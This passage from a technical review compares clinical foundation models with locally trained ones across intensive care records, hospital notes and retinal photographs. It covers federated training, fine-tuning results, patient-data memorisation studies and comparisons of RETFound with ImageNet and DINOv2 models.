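The gains in predicting death are also small, between 0.005 and 0.015. The clearer benefit of starting from the MIMIC weights was avoiding failed training runs. Local training failed to learn in one run out of four on both eICU and HiRID, and AUROC dropped to 0.773 and 0.714 respectively. This never happened in Amsterdam, where 17% of patients died, compared with 6.5% in eICU and 9.3% in HiRID. A hospital could also just detect the failure on its validation data and train again from a different random start.

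The features learned in Boston seem to help mainly as a starting point for retraining the whole network. When the team froze the recurrent layer and retrained only the layers above it, the mortality model scored 0.926 in Amsterdam and 0.931 on eICU, both below local training, and 0.977 on HiRID, slightly above it.

All the mortality scores are inflated because the test uses the last 48 hours of each stay, so it compares patients who are about to die with patients who are about to leave. The same fine-tuned models had AUROCs between 0.824 and 0.906 when tested 24 hours earlier, and between 0.729 and 0.789 when tested 72 hours earlier. The predicted risks were also bunched too closely together, so a hospital would have to recalibrate them before use.

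The unchanged model's score of 0.489 in Amsterdam is harder to explain. Pardo and colleagues attribute it to differences in patients and measurement practice, but they also cite an earlier mortality model, by Lim and colleagues, that reached about 0.87 on the same database without adaptation. So Amsterdam's patients can't be the whole reason, and something about this model or its inputs probably contributed.

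### Why death and discharge might transfer differently

Pardo and colleagues argue that this is because organ failure looks much the same in Boston and Bern, while discharge depends on free beds, step-down wards and local policy. If so, discharge involves concept shift, since two patients with identical measurements could leave at different times in different hospitals.

Some other results also suggest that locally trained models do relatively well at predicting long stays. In the study by Guo and colleagues, long stays were the only outcome for which locally trained trees beat the adapted Stanford records model at both hospitals. *MedJev* (2026) tested a model that makes medical predictions without local training and counted how many labelled patients a local model needed to match it. For stays longer than seven days, a simple classifier based on word frequencies needed about 200 patients.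 For death in hospital, neither of the two local methods matched the model with up to 1,000 patients.

Fine-tuning could also have helped more with death than with discharge because deaths were much rarer. The sensitivities and predictive values in the Pardo study imply that between 43% and 61% of the discharge windows were positive, and each stay supplied about four windows. If HiRID's training data resembled its test data, they contained roughly 680 deaths and 15,000 positive discharge windows. Pretrained weights are most useful when positive cases are scarce, so this difference could produce the pattern even if both outcomes depended equally on physiology. The training failures also occurred only where deaths were rarest. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the comparison with equal numbers of deaths and discharges.

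*SLICES* (2026), a benchmark of pretraining methods for intensive care, is evidence against the simple version of the explanation. It pretrained a network to fill in hidden measurements, using either MIMIC-IV or eICU, and then fine-tuned it on each database. On eICU, the average error in predicting the remaining length of stay was 1.966 days after pretraining on MIMIC-IV, 1.964 after pretraining on eICU and 1.997 with no pretraining. Pretraining elsewhere therefore worked about as well as pretraining locally, even though length of stay supposedly depends on local organisation. For acute kidney injury, a strongly physiological outcome, training from scratch did best.

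Predictions of length of stay improved by only about 45 minutes, so this is not a strong case for transfer either. The two studies also transferred different kinds of knowledge. The *SLICES* network had learned how measurements relate to each other, without using discharge times, whereas the Pardo network had learned Boston's discharge decisions. The first kind would plausibly transfer more easily between hospitals.

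Mortality models can also learn local testing habits, using the timing and frequency of tests as a sign of how worried staff are about a patient. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) found that these patterns improved predictions of death in eICU. The benefit disappeared when the researchers removed half the observations, and with only a quarter left, the model that used the patterns did worse than the one without them. Retraining on equally sparse records restored the advantage. A mortality model could therefore become less accurate when a hospital changes how often it takes blood, even if the patients stay the same.

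The patient population also matters. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (Dam, de Bruin and colleagues, 2025) covers 44,837 patients at three Dutch hospitals. Its model, which uses gradient-boosted trees and is not a foundation model, predicts whether a patient who leaves intensive care will return or die within seven days. That outcome depends on both physiology and the decision to discharge. At Amsterdam UMC, the local model had an AUROC of 0.765. Models from two teaching hospitals, OLVG and Maasstad, scored 0.705 and 0.697 there, and one trained on both hospitals' data scored 0.711.

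Most of that loss comes from how the models ranked cardiac surgery patients against everyone else. The OLVG model trailed the local one by 0.018 among cardiac patients and 0.021 among the rest, but by 0.060 overall. The overall gap was larger because the OLVG model overestimated risk more for Amsterdam's cardiac patients than for its other patients. It predicted an average risk of 8.5% for cardiac patients, of whom 2.2% returned or died, and 11.3% for the others, of whom 9.2% did. It therefore ranked many low-risk cardiac patients above higher-risk patients from other specialties.

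Recalibrating predictions for all patients together would leave their risk ranking unchanged, but recalibrating separately for cardiac patients should recover much of the lost ranking accuracy. The same check makes sense for a fine-tuned foundation model, because pretraining gives it no information about the risk of cardiac surgery at a particular hospital.

### ICareFM and time-to-event pretraining

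The models so far come from one or a few hospitals. Burger, Chopard and colleagues (2025) attempted a more general model, ICareFM, in *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*. They pretrained it on over a billion measurements from 650,000 stays in the United States, Europe and China. The pretraining uses a time-to-event objective, so the model learns to predict both whether and when an event will happen.

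Suppose the event is a dangerous fall in blood pressure. A conventional label would record whether it happens within 24 hours. A patient who leaves after 10 hours without the event has no clear label, and the record is called censored. Dropping such patients would waste data and bias the sample, but a time-to-event model can learn from the 10 hours of data.

A common way to do this is to divide the future into intervals and have the model predict a hazard λₖ for each one. The hazard is the rate at which the event occurs among patients who have not yet had it. If dₖ is the number of hours in interval k before time t, the chance of reaching t without the event is

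S(t) = exp(−Σ λₖdₖ)

and the risk of having had it by then is 1 − S(t). With a hazard of 0.02 per hour for the first 12 hours and 0.01 for the next 12, the sum is 0.36 and the 24-hour risk is 30%.

For each patient, training minimises

loss = Σ λₖdₖ − δ log λ_K

where the sum runs over the hours observed before the event or the end of the record. If the event happened, δ is 1 and K is the interval in which it occurred. If the record ended first, δ is 0. The first term penalises high hazards during hours when nothing happened, and the second rewards a high hazard at the moment of the event. The patient who left after 10 hours contributes only the first term.

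*MOTOR* (2023), the Stanford model that the Columbia team had wanted to test, uses this form of the objective for 8,192 kinds of event at once. ICareFM has its own version for irregular bedside measurements. Its pretraining is self-supervised, so the events have to come from the record, without clinician labels. A simple example would be a blood pressure reading below a fixed level. A model trained on many such events can learn about deterioration in general and estimate risk over any horizon its hazards cover.

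Burger and colleagues report that ICareFM consistently outperformed conventional models and other foundation models, including at hospitals absent from its training data and on tasks it had not been trained to do. The most concrete result for a single hospital comes from a talk by Moritz Fuchs, who co-authored the ICareFM preprint. CAIM (2026), a centre at the Medical University of Vienna, published the talk's abstract. By then the team had harmonised over 1.1 million stays from 16 datasets, one of them from the Robert Bosch hospital in Germany.

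Fuchs's team measured local patient equivalence on seven prediction tasks. This is the number of labelled local patients a hospital would need to train its own model to match the foundation model's performance. At the Robert Bosch hospital, an adapted version of ICareFM outperformed local models trained on over 60,000 stays. Few hospitals could collect that many intensive care stays within a decade.

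That number depends on how good the local models are, since a poorly designed one may never match ICareFM, however much data it gets. The number also applies to ICareFM after adaptation to the hospital's own patients, so it doesn't show how well the original model would work at a hospital with no usable records.

In *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, Jagd, DeVries and Winther (2025) built a smaller open model because ICareFM's code and weights were not public at the time. They pretrained it to forecast measurements on two databases and fine-tuned it to predict death on a third. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises what share of flagged patients have the outcome. A model that guesses at random scores about the outcome's frequency, so AUPRC values are much lower than AUROC values.

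| Labelled stays | eICU: local training | eICU: fine-tuned | MIMIC-IV: local training | MIMIC-IV: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.209 | 0.284 | 0.261 | 0.290 |
| 5,000 | 0.301 | 0.339 | 0.350 | 0.381 |
| 9,000 | 0.316 | 0.352 | 0.384 | 0.388 |

The eICU columns are the better test of a new hospital, because the model for MIMIC-IV had already been trained on MIMIC-III, an older database from the same Boston hospital. On eICU, fine-tuning with 5,000 stays beat local training with 9,000. On MIMIC-IV, local training nearly matched fine-tuning at 9,000 stays. Jagd and colleagues compared their model only with other neural networks, so the results don't show whether it would outperform boosted trees, which were hard to beat on ordinary hospital records.

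### Sharing a model across three health systems

A hospital could also train a model jointly with others. Pooling patient records raises privacy problems, but federated training doesn't require it. Each hospital trains a copy of the same model on its own patients and sends only the resulting weights to a central server. The server averages the weights and returns the average as the starting point for the next round.

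*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the alternatives on 122,251 intensive care hospitalisations from the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess. The foundation model has 76.9 million weights and learns to predict the next event in a stay. Linear probes then predict 12 outcomes after the first 24 hours, including death, ventilation and severe lab abnormalities. The table shows AUROC averaged over outcomes and hospitals.

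| Model | Trained at the same site | Trained at another site | Pooled data | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on codes | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.776 | – |
| Boosted trees | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.795 | – |
| Event model, one pass through the data | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.800 | 0.781 |
| Event model, five passes | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.816 | – |

The event models lost much less performance than the trees when moved to new hospitals. The better-trained event model lost 0.025, compared with 0.079 for the trees. The test design may explain part of this difference. The paper describes fitting the probes on each dataset's own training patients. If the team also did this for transferred models, the event models were adapted using local labels, while the trees from another site were not.

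Pooling helped surprisingly little. It raised the number of hospitalisations available for training at Chicago from about 15,400 to about 85,600, but the better-trained event model's AUROC there improved by only 0.004. Federated training scored slightly below local training on average, though it came within about 0.02 of pooling and gained most of its benefit within five to ten rounds. The method of combining weights mattered more than the number of rounds, since an adaptive method scored 0.12 to 0.14 lower than plain averaging.

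The federated model was most useful to a hospital with little data. Burkhart and colleagues trained it at two of the health systems and compared it with local models trained on increasing numbers of examples at the third. The local models became competitive at about 3,000 examples, although the number varied by hospital and performance measure.

This is far below the 60,000 stays at the Robert Bosch hospital, but the two comparisons used different models and outcomes. ICareFM drew on data from many more hospitals and had been adapted to local patients, whereas Burkhart's shared model came from two health systems and had not been trained on data from the third. Neither number is therefore a general threshold for when a hospital should stop using a model developed elsewhere.

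### Fine-tuning with a tenth of the local data

Hur, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*, tested whether the way a model represents records affects how well it adapts. They compared two methods on seven datasets from the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria, six of them from intensive care. YAIB uses 48 clinical variables that researchers match by hand between hospitals. ReMed turns every event into text and, in this study, translates Dutch and German words into English, so the variables need no matching. Both methods learn from labelled outcomes at the source hospital, so the experiment tests transfer in general more than it tests foundation models.

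When Hur and colleagues trained separate models for each dataset, YAIB averaged 0.780 and ReMed 0.776. Training on all seven datasets together lowered YAIB to 0.774 and raised ReMed to 0.788. They suggest that text keeps more of each hospital's information, which becomes useful when a model learns from several hospitals.

That advantage did not carry over to a new site with few labels. For every pair of datasets, the team trained each method on one and fine-tuned it on 10% of the other's training data. The two methods performed similarly on average, and neither was consistently better. When fine-tuned on all the target data, both performed close to models trained on the target alone, so training on the source hospital's data first added little.

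The 10% fine-tuning sample ranged from about 540 to 7,900 stays across sites, because the datasets held 6,739 to 98,904 stays and 80% of each was used for training. The scores are also averaged across death, length of stay, kidney injury and lab results, so they can't show whether ReMed was better for some outcomes and YAIB for others.

For a hospital near the lower end of that range, a simpler model may be worth trying first. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* found that generalised additive models, which add up a separate effect for each variable, transferred better between intensive care units than more complex models and needed substantially less local data. ReMed, however, avoids the need to match variables by hand, which a small hospital may find harder than obtaining another few hundred labelled stays.

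## Language models fine-tuned on one health system's notes

Clinicians record much patient information only in free text, including how well someone can walk and how they responded to treatment. A language model can read those notes directly, so nobody has to match codes between hospitals. A hospital can pretrain such a model on its own notes, fine-tune one built elsewhere, or query a general-purpose model without further training (zero-shot use).

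NYU Langone, a large health system in New York, has compared all three. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced Lang1, a family of models with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They pretrained the models from scratch on 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from NYU's records and 627 billion from the internet. Some of the numbers changed between the paper's first version, in November 2025, and its revision in March 2026.

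The team tested the models on ReMedE, a benchmark of five tasks drawn from 668,331 notes. The model reads a note and predicts readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, length of stay, denial of the insurance claim, or the patient's score on an index of chronic illness. Each task is a multiple-choice question, and the team used the probability the model assigned to each answer as the predicted risk. The number of labelled notes for fine-tuning ranged from 41,842 for insurance denial to 362,259 for readmission, far more than most hospitals could collect.

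The table gives AUROC over the five tasks from the revised version, which reports it as a percentage.

| Model | Training on the task | Mean AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.595 | 0.494–0.698 |
| DeepSeek R1, 671 billion weights | None | 0.725 | 0.604–0.942 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Full fine-tuning | 0.724 | 0.644–0.788 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama, 70 billion | LoRA | 0.805 | 0.704–0.915 |
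| Lang1, 1 billion | Full fine-tuning | 0.852 | 0.767–0.959 |

In the November 2025 version, zero-shot scores ranged from 0.366 (worse than chance) to 0.717 on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, predicting death, the best zero-shot model reached 0.942. Fine-tuned Lang1-1B beat the best zero-shot score on all five tasks, by between 0.017 (death) and 0.237 (insurance denial). In the same version, it reportedly led other fine-tuned models by 0.036 to 0.068. Its lead over the 70-billion-parameter model fits that range, but in the revised version it leads the small Llama model by an average of 0.128.

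GPT-4o's scores are probably too low. The team couldn't see the model's probabilities, so for most tasks they asked each question ten times and counted the answers. A yes-or-no question can then have only eleven risk levels, so many patients get the same score. The team also used only 1,000 examples for most tasks, which would include about 18 deaths.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and size

Most of Lang1's performance on these tasks comes from fine-tuning. The team tested the model zero-shot throughout pretraining, and its reading comprehension improved while its AUROC on the hospital tasks stayed near or below chance. General instruction training didn't help either in the revised version, so the low AUROC probably wasn't just a failure to follow the instruction to pick an answer. Predicting the next word of a discharge note provides little training signal about whether the patient came back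 three weeks later.

Labels from different tasks can be used to fine-tune the same model. Fine-tuning on readmission alone improved predictions on the other four tasks, and one model trained on all five scored within 0.01 of the separate model for each task.

The benefit of clinical pretraining is harder to measure. With all the readmission labels, pretrained Lang1-1B beat the same network started from random weights by 0.070 in the November 2025 version and by 0.047 in the revised one, but both figures include the effect of the internet text. The small Llama, pretrained on 9 trillion tokens of general text, is a better comparison for isolating the effect of the clinical notes, but the gap of 0.128 looks too large. Fine-tuned Llama scored at most 0.788 on any task, including predicting death, where DeepSeek R1 scored 0.942 without fine-tuning. *ClinStructor* (2025) fine-tuned the same Llama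 model to predict death from full admission notes and reached 0.862. The patients and note lengths differed, but NYU's Llama may have been poorly fine-tuned.

An earlier NYU model, NYUTron, gives a more believable estimate. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, pretrained the 109-million-weight model on 7.25 million notes. When fine-tuned on all the readmission labels, its AUROC was 0.024 to 0.032 higher than that of similar models pretrained on non-clinical text. Its advantage over a randomly initialised model was mainly that it needed fewer labels. NYUTron reached an AUROC of 0.75 with about 10,000 labelled notes, while the randomly initialised model needed 100,000.

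With enough labelled examples, a model pretrained partly on University of Florida notes performed about as well as NYUTron, which was pretrained on NYU notes. It did worse with 1,000 examples, but results at that size varied a lot between runs, so the difference is uncertain. For a hospital with limited computing power, the NYUTron study recommends fine-tuning a model pretrained elsewhere, preferably on clinical text.

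Model size mattered least among the models pretrained on NYU notes. The 7-billion-parameter Lang1 was only marginally better than the 1-billion-parameter version, which scored only slightly above NYUTron on average despite having nine times as many parameters and 14.5 times as much clinical text. Size may matter more for general models, since the 70-billion-parameter model did much better than the small Llama. However, the team adapted the 70-billion-parameter model only with LoRA, applied to two matrices in each attention layer, so the comparison doesn't show what full fine-tuning would achieve. In *ClinStructor*, scores for predicting death rose from 0.856 with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.889 with 8 billion.

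Training Lang1-1B took 30 days on 64 high-end processors and cost about $180,000. Jiang and colleagues compare this to a routine IT upgrade for a large health system. Getting enough notes is a bigger obstacle for a small hospital, because NYU's came from 11.7 million patients.

### Tests in Boston and on later patients

The external test used MIMIC-III, the older Boston intensive care database. In both versions of the paper, Lang1-1B scored 0.012 lower on this database when fine-tuned on NYU readmissions than when fine-tuned on Boston readmissions. The November 2025 version reports gaps of 0.004 to 0.018 across readmission, death and length of stay, roughly within the standard error.

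The small gaps are encouraging, but the test could easily have missed larger ones. The Boston mortality dataset has 5,658 notes, and the tenth used for testing includes about 60 deaths. With that many deaths and an AUROC of 0.85, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.03.

The small Llama scored 0.025 higher in Boston when fine-tuned on NYU readmissions than when fine-tuned on Boston's own. NYU had 8.6 times as many labelled notes, and the advantage disappeared when the team cut the NYU data to the size of Boston's. If a model has not seen clinical notes before fine-tuning, a larger set of labelled notes from elsewhere can evidently help more than a smaller local set.

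All the ReMedE scores come from 2024 patients, while the fine-tuning notes for four of the tasks end in May 2021. This gap makes the test stricter than a random split. In the November 2025 version, both Lang1-1B and NYUTron performed worse on later test data. Lang1-1B's AUROC for readmission was 0.765 in 2024. Some of those patients also had notes in the training data, but excluding them raised the score slightly, to 0.770.

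NYUTron's AUROC for predicting readmission was 0.841 on a random split and 0.802 on patients from the second half of 2021. When NYU ran it live from January to April 2022, without acting on its predictions, the AUROC was 0.787. It identified 82.3% of the 3,271 readmissions, but only 20.6% of the patients it flagged were readmitted. These figures imply that it flagged about 13,000 of the 29,286 discharges, so a hospital that phoned every flagged patient would be making calls for nearly half of its discharges.

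### Fine-tuning for each hospital separately

Hospitals in one health system could pool their labels or fine-tune separately. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, tested both at four hospitals by fine-tuning NYUTron to predict readmission from admission notes. The table gives AUROC on new patients from July to December 2021. The last column shows a third method, which added similar notes from the other hospitals.

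| Hospital | Local labelled notes | Tuned on all four | Tuned locally | Relative change | Similar notes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 | −0.87% | – |
| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 | +0.25% | – |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 | +2.39% | 0.679 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 | +11.74% | 0.500 |

The percentages are relative to the shared model's AUROC, so the 11.74% gain at Hospital 4 is a rise of 0.06. This moved the model from chance to slightly above chance, which is still too poor to use. Local tuning also reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.22 at Hospital 4 and from 0.27 to 0.08 at Hospital 3.

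The shared model's objective helps explain why the smaller hospitals gained more. Fine-tuning on all the notes minimises

L = Σ (n_h / N) L_h

where L_h is the average error at hospital h, n_h is its number of notes and N is the total. Hospital 1 has 63% of the notes and Hospital 4 has 2%. If the same wording implies different risks at the two hospitals, the shared model will mostly fit Hospital 1. Local tuning removes that bias but leaves the model with fewer labels, so its estimates are noisier. Hospital 1 gains almost nothing from the trade, because the shared model already fits it, and it gives up 59,000 notes from elsewhere.

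Hospitals 3 and 4 have similar numbers of notes but very different gains, so size can't fully explain the difference. The shared model scored 0.709 at Hospital 4 on a random test set from the training period. Something about later or new patients there must have caused much of the drop to 0.512, which left more room for improvement.

The gain at Hospital 4 could also be partly due to chance. If the hospital supplied the same share of the later test notes as of the training notes, it had about 440 test notes, with about 63 readmissions. The standard error of each AUROC would then be about 0.04, so a difference of 0.06 is not convincing even if the two models' results are fairly strongly correlated. The gain of 0.017 at Hospital 3 is even weaker evidence.

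To address the shortage of labels, Rahman and colleagues added notes from other hospitals, selecting those whose embeddings closely resembled those of notes from Hospital 3 or 4. This raised AUROC on the random test set from 0.712 to 0.751 at Hospital 3 and from 0.709 to 0.748 at Hospital 4, but it made predictions worse for the later patients.

The selection was so loose that each hospital's training set had more than 100,000 notes. Hospital 4's own notes could therefore make up at most 3% of its set, and the model again learned mostly from other hospitals' notes. Two patients with similar notes may also have different chances of readmission if one hospital arranges better follow-up.

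Sharing unlabelled notes seems to work better. The NYUTron study pretrained models on notes from Manhattan, Brooklyn or all NYU sites, then fine-tuned them in either Manhattan or Brooklyn. Pretraining on notes from all sites and fine-tuning at the test hospital gave the best results in both places. Pretraining on pooled notes teaches the model how clinicians write without teaching it any one hospital's readmission rates.

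### Newer general models on hospital notes

The opposing view is that general models are improving so quickly that local tuning is becoming unnecessary. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) made an early case for this by using careful prompts to improve GPT-4's performance on medical benchmarks, though these tested medical questions rather than hospital notes. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that clinical models with 345 million weights substantially outperformed prompting on clinical text, even when fine-tuned on limited labelled data. Both papers, like GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are old by the standards of the field.

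For prediction, the best recent evidence in favor of general models comes from Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*. They gave Qwen3-8B, an untuned model with 8 billion weights, discharge summaries from Boston cancer patients and asked whether each patient would die within 90 days. Its average AUROC over 11 cancers was 0.858, about the same as classifiers trained on 264 to 1,733 local records per cancer. A linear probe trained on 8,126 records reached 0.868, and an untuned 32-billion-weight version of the model reached 0.871.

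The hospital would still need labels to act on these predictions. At the default threshold, the model predicted death for 36% of patients, while 16% died. Its accuracy was 75.1%, lower than the 83.6% it would have reached by predicting that everyone survives. Using labelled patients to choose a threshold for each cancer raised accuracy to 86.5%. Showing the model five similar patients and their outcomes made it predict death less often but lowered its AUROC by 0.034.

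Zhan and colleagues compared the model with simple classifiers, not with a fine-tuned language model. They also tested the prediction of death, the one task on which zero-shot models did well at NYU. Jiang and colleagues suggest that signs of approaching death in hospital notes resemble those in the published medical literature, which general models are trained on. Insurance denials depend on insurers' rules and local paperwork, which appear much less in public text.

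Evidence on emergency triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) favours fine-tuning. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) found that small fine-tuned models could match or beat zero-shot Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 at choosing the exact urgency level, though these are not the newest commercial models.

General models do better at answering simple questions when the information is already in the notes. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested untuned models on 1,664 questions about 183 breast cancer patients. Accuracy within one model family rose from 50.4% with 7 billion weights to 94.8% with 70 billion. A hospital could probably use the larger model for such questions without fine-tuning, though it would have to check the answers.

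Detailed labelling is harder for untuned models because the labelling scheme contains conventions that a model can't easily infer from a prompt. Dalmia (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction*, found that untuned models matched or beat fine-tuned ones at deciding whether a passage in a discharge note called for action, but fine-tuned models were better at sorting the actions into detailed categories. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) tested models on marking medical terms by type. Without tuning, all nine main language models did worse than two fine-tuned BERT models, which are an older and much smaller design. The best untuned model scored 0.337 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed terms and false finds.

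None of these 2026 studies compares the summaries that tuned and untuned models write for clinicians. The nearest evidence comes from Zhan and colleagues, who had Qwen3-8B summarise the discharge notes before predicting death. Its zero-shot AUROC barely changed, so the summaries must have kept most of the information about prognosis, but a doctor might still find errors or omissions in them.

The evidence for skipping fine-tuning is therefore good for answering simple questions about a record and fairly good for ranking patients by risk of death. For predicting readmission and insurance denial, the evidence still favors fine-tuning, although none of these studies tested the strongest general models of late 2026 on those tasks.

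### Patient text in the weights

Training on notes creates a privacy risk because a language model can reproduce parts of its training text. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found 3,192 pieces of protected health information, such as dates and places, in 10,000 outputs from a fine-tuned Llama model.

How much patient information a model leaks depends on what the person prompting it already knows. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, continued pretraining a 9-billion-parameter model on 378,035 identifiable notes from American family practices. When they prompted it to write notes about particular patients, giving it only public facts such as age and occupation, it revealed sensitive diagnoses no better than chance.

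By contrast, the model copied training text in 95.9% of its outputs when Ronaghi and colleagues supplied the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice, all of which might appear on an appointment reminder. The outputs also distinguished patients with a recorded abortion from those without one (AUROC 0.91), and patients with HIV from those without it (AUROC 0.82). The researchers included matched patients from outside the training data to check that the model wasn't guessing from age and sex.

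Some of the copying was harmless, since 36% of the matched text was standard template wording. The team also chose only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, to estimate an upper bound on the harm. But hospital notes contain many such diagnoses, and clinicians often copy text between notes, which makes a model more likely to memorise it.

A model fine-tuned only to answer yes or no can still leak patient information. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that models can leak personal details that appeared only in their inputs and never in the answers they were trained to give. Extracting such details is harder through a service that returns only a risk score than from a copy of the model's weights. The type of model probably matters too. Ronaghi and colleagues cite a 2021 attempt to extract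 patients' names and conditions from a BERT model trained on hospital notes, which recovered little. NYUTron is a BERT-type model, whereas Lang1 generates text.

Jiang and colleagues argue that in-house models protect privacy because patient data never leave the institution, but this holds only while the models' weights stay there too. NYU Langone's Consortium for Operational Medical AI distributes NYUTron to other institutions, and a small hospital that wants a model pretrained on clinical notes depends on someone sharing one. Removing names and dates from the notes first may not be enough to protect privacy, since Jiang and colleagues warn that language models may be able to re-identify such notes.

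Differential privacy, a more formal protection, limits how much any one training record can change the weights and adds random noise to hide the remaining influence. Szep and colleagues found that it greatly reduced leakage in some settings but could make training unstable. Accuracy usually drops more with fewer records, because the same amount of noise is larger relative to what the model can learn from them. A hospital with 3,451 labelled notes would probably lose more accuracy than one with 100,000.

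## Retinal photographs: a specialist model against general ones

The NYU studies left it unclear how much pretraining on clinical notes adds to pretraining on general text. Retinal photographs offer a better test of specialist pretraining. Screening programmes use these colour pictures of the back of the eye to look for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the small blood vessels. Labelled collections are available from several countries, so researchers can use the same images to fine-tune a model pretrained on images of eyes and one pretrained on everyday photographs.

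*A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images* (2023) introduced RETFound, a specialist model with 303 million weights. Its developers took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and continued pretraining on 1.6 million unlabelled retinal images. About 904,000 were photographs and the rest were OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section. The paper reported that RETFound consistently beat several comparison models at diagnosing eye disease and at predicting heart failure and heart attacks, with fewer labelled images. Later studies tested this claim against stronger models.

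### Masked-image pretraining

RETFound's pretext task is to fill in missing parts of an image. The training program cuts each image into small square patches and hides most of them. An encoder processes the visible patches, and a smaller network, the decoder, predicts the pixels of the hidden ones. If M is the set of hidden patches, xᵢ the true pixels of patch i and x̂ᵢ the predicted ones, training minimises

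loss = (1/|M|) Σ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

To continue a blood vessel across a hidden patch, the encoder has to represent how vessels branch and taper. After pretraining, developers discard the decoder and put a classifier on top of the encoder. One weakness of the pretraining is that the loss counts every hidden pixel equally. A microaneurysm, an early sign of retinopathy, covers very few pixels, so predicting healthy retina in its place barely increases the loss.

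### RETFound against ImageNet models

*Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective as a Retinal-Specific Foundation Model...?* (Yew, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared RETFound with three networks pretrained on labelled everyday photographs: ResNet50, an older convolutional network, and two transformers, ViT-Base and SwinV2. SwinV2 also analyses the image at several scales. The team fine-tuned all four models to detect visual impairment, cataract, diabetic retinopathy and glaucoma, mostly on photographs from a population study in Singapore.

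With all the training data, the models were largely comparable. RETFound's AUROC ranged from 0.938 to 0.966 across the four eye conditions, and the other models' from 0.914 to 0.965. With 500 or fewer training images for retinopathy, however, RETFound beat ResNet50 and ViT-Base but was statistically indistinguishable from SwinV2. RETFound and SwinV2 were also statistically indistinguishable for glaucoma with 400 images or fewer. For cataract and visual impairment, all the models remained comparable even with 100 images.

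RETFound did better at detecting diseases outside the eye, which can leave faint traces in the retinal vessels. With 100 training images, it scored 0.648 for diabetes, against 0.612 for ResNet50 and 0.580 for SwinV2. For high blood pressure, it scored 0.705, against 0.634 for ResNet50 and 0.648 for SwinV2. For chronic kidney disease, it scored 0.822, against 0.778 for SwinV2 and 0.743 for ViT-Base. These advantages mostly disappeared on the full datasets.

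The training settings may have exaggerated some of the small-sample gaps. The three ImageNet models used a fixed learning rate of 0.00001 for 40 passes through the data. With 100 images in batches of 16, that is about 280 small updates, which is not many for a network with a new, randomly initialised classifier. RETFound was trained for 50 passes at a much higher base learning rate, reduced for its earlier layers. SwinV2 kept up with RETFound on eye diseases using the same settings as ResNet50, so those settings can work, but nobody tested whether ResNet50 would have done better with different ones.

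| Model | Memory for fine-tuning | Images processed per second |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 2.3 GB | 101.3 |
| ViT-Base | 3.4 GB | 90.1 |
| SwinV2 | 11.4 GB | 70.1 |
| RETFound | 12.3 GB | 60.7 |

RETFound needs over five times as much memory as ResNet50, but only 8% more than SwinV2, its closest competitor on eye diseases. The difference in speed hardly matters to a clinic, since even RETFound can process the few hundred photographs taken in a day in seconds.

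Pretraining on retinal photographs did not prevent performance from dropping between sites. RETFound models fine-tuned on 400 or fewer Singapore images scored 0.730 to 0.740 for high blood pressure in another Singapore study, but 0.599 to 0.622 in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. Yew and colleagues attribute such drops to differences in ethnicity, though the cameras and recruitment also differed.

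### DINOv2 and DINOv3

The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.4 million images, which is small by current standards. Meta trained DINOv2 on 142 million everyday photographs and its successor, DINOv3, on about 1.7 billion. Both use self-distillation, in which a "student" network receives one crop of a photograph and learns to match the output of a "teacher" network on another crop. The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student. This training favors features that stay the same across views of one image and differ between images, without requiring the model to reproduce pixels.

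*Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior...?* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares RETFound with three sizes of DINOv2, all fine-tuned with RETFound's original procedure. The table gives AUROC. Unless marked, the DINOv2 figure is for the size that scored best on that test, which slightly favours DINOv2. The "new source" columns give the fine-tuned models' results on a different dataset: Messidor-2 from France for retinopathy, PAPILA from Spain for glaucoma, and UK Biobank for the rest.

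| Outcome | Same source: DINOv2 | Same source: RETFound | New source: DINOv2 | New source: RETFound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.952 | 0.944 | 0.817 | 0.725 |
| Glaucoma | 0.958 | 0.940 | 0.625 | 0.558 |
| Heart failure within 3 years | 0.771 | 0.796 | 0.623 | 0.674 |
| Heart attack within 3 years | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.559 | 0.594 |
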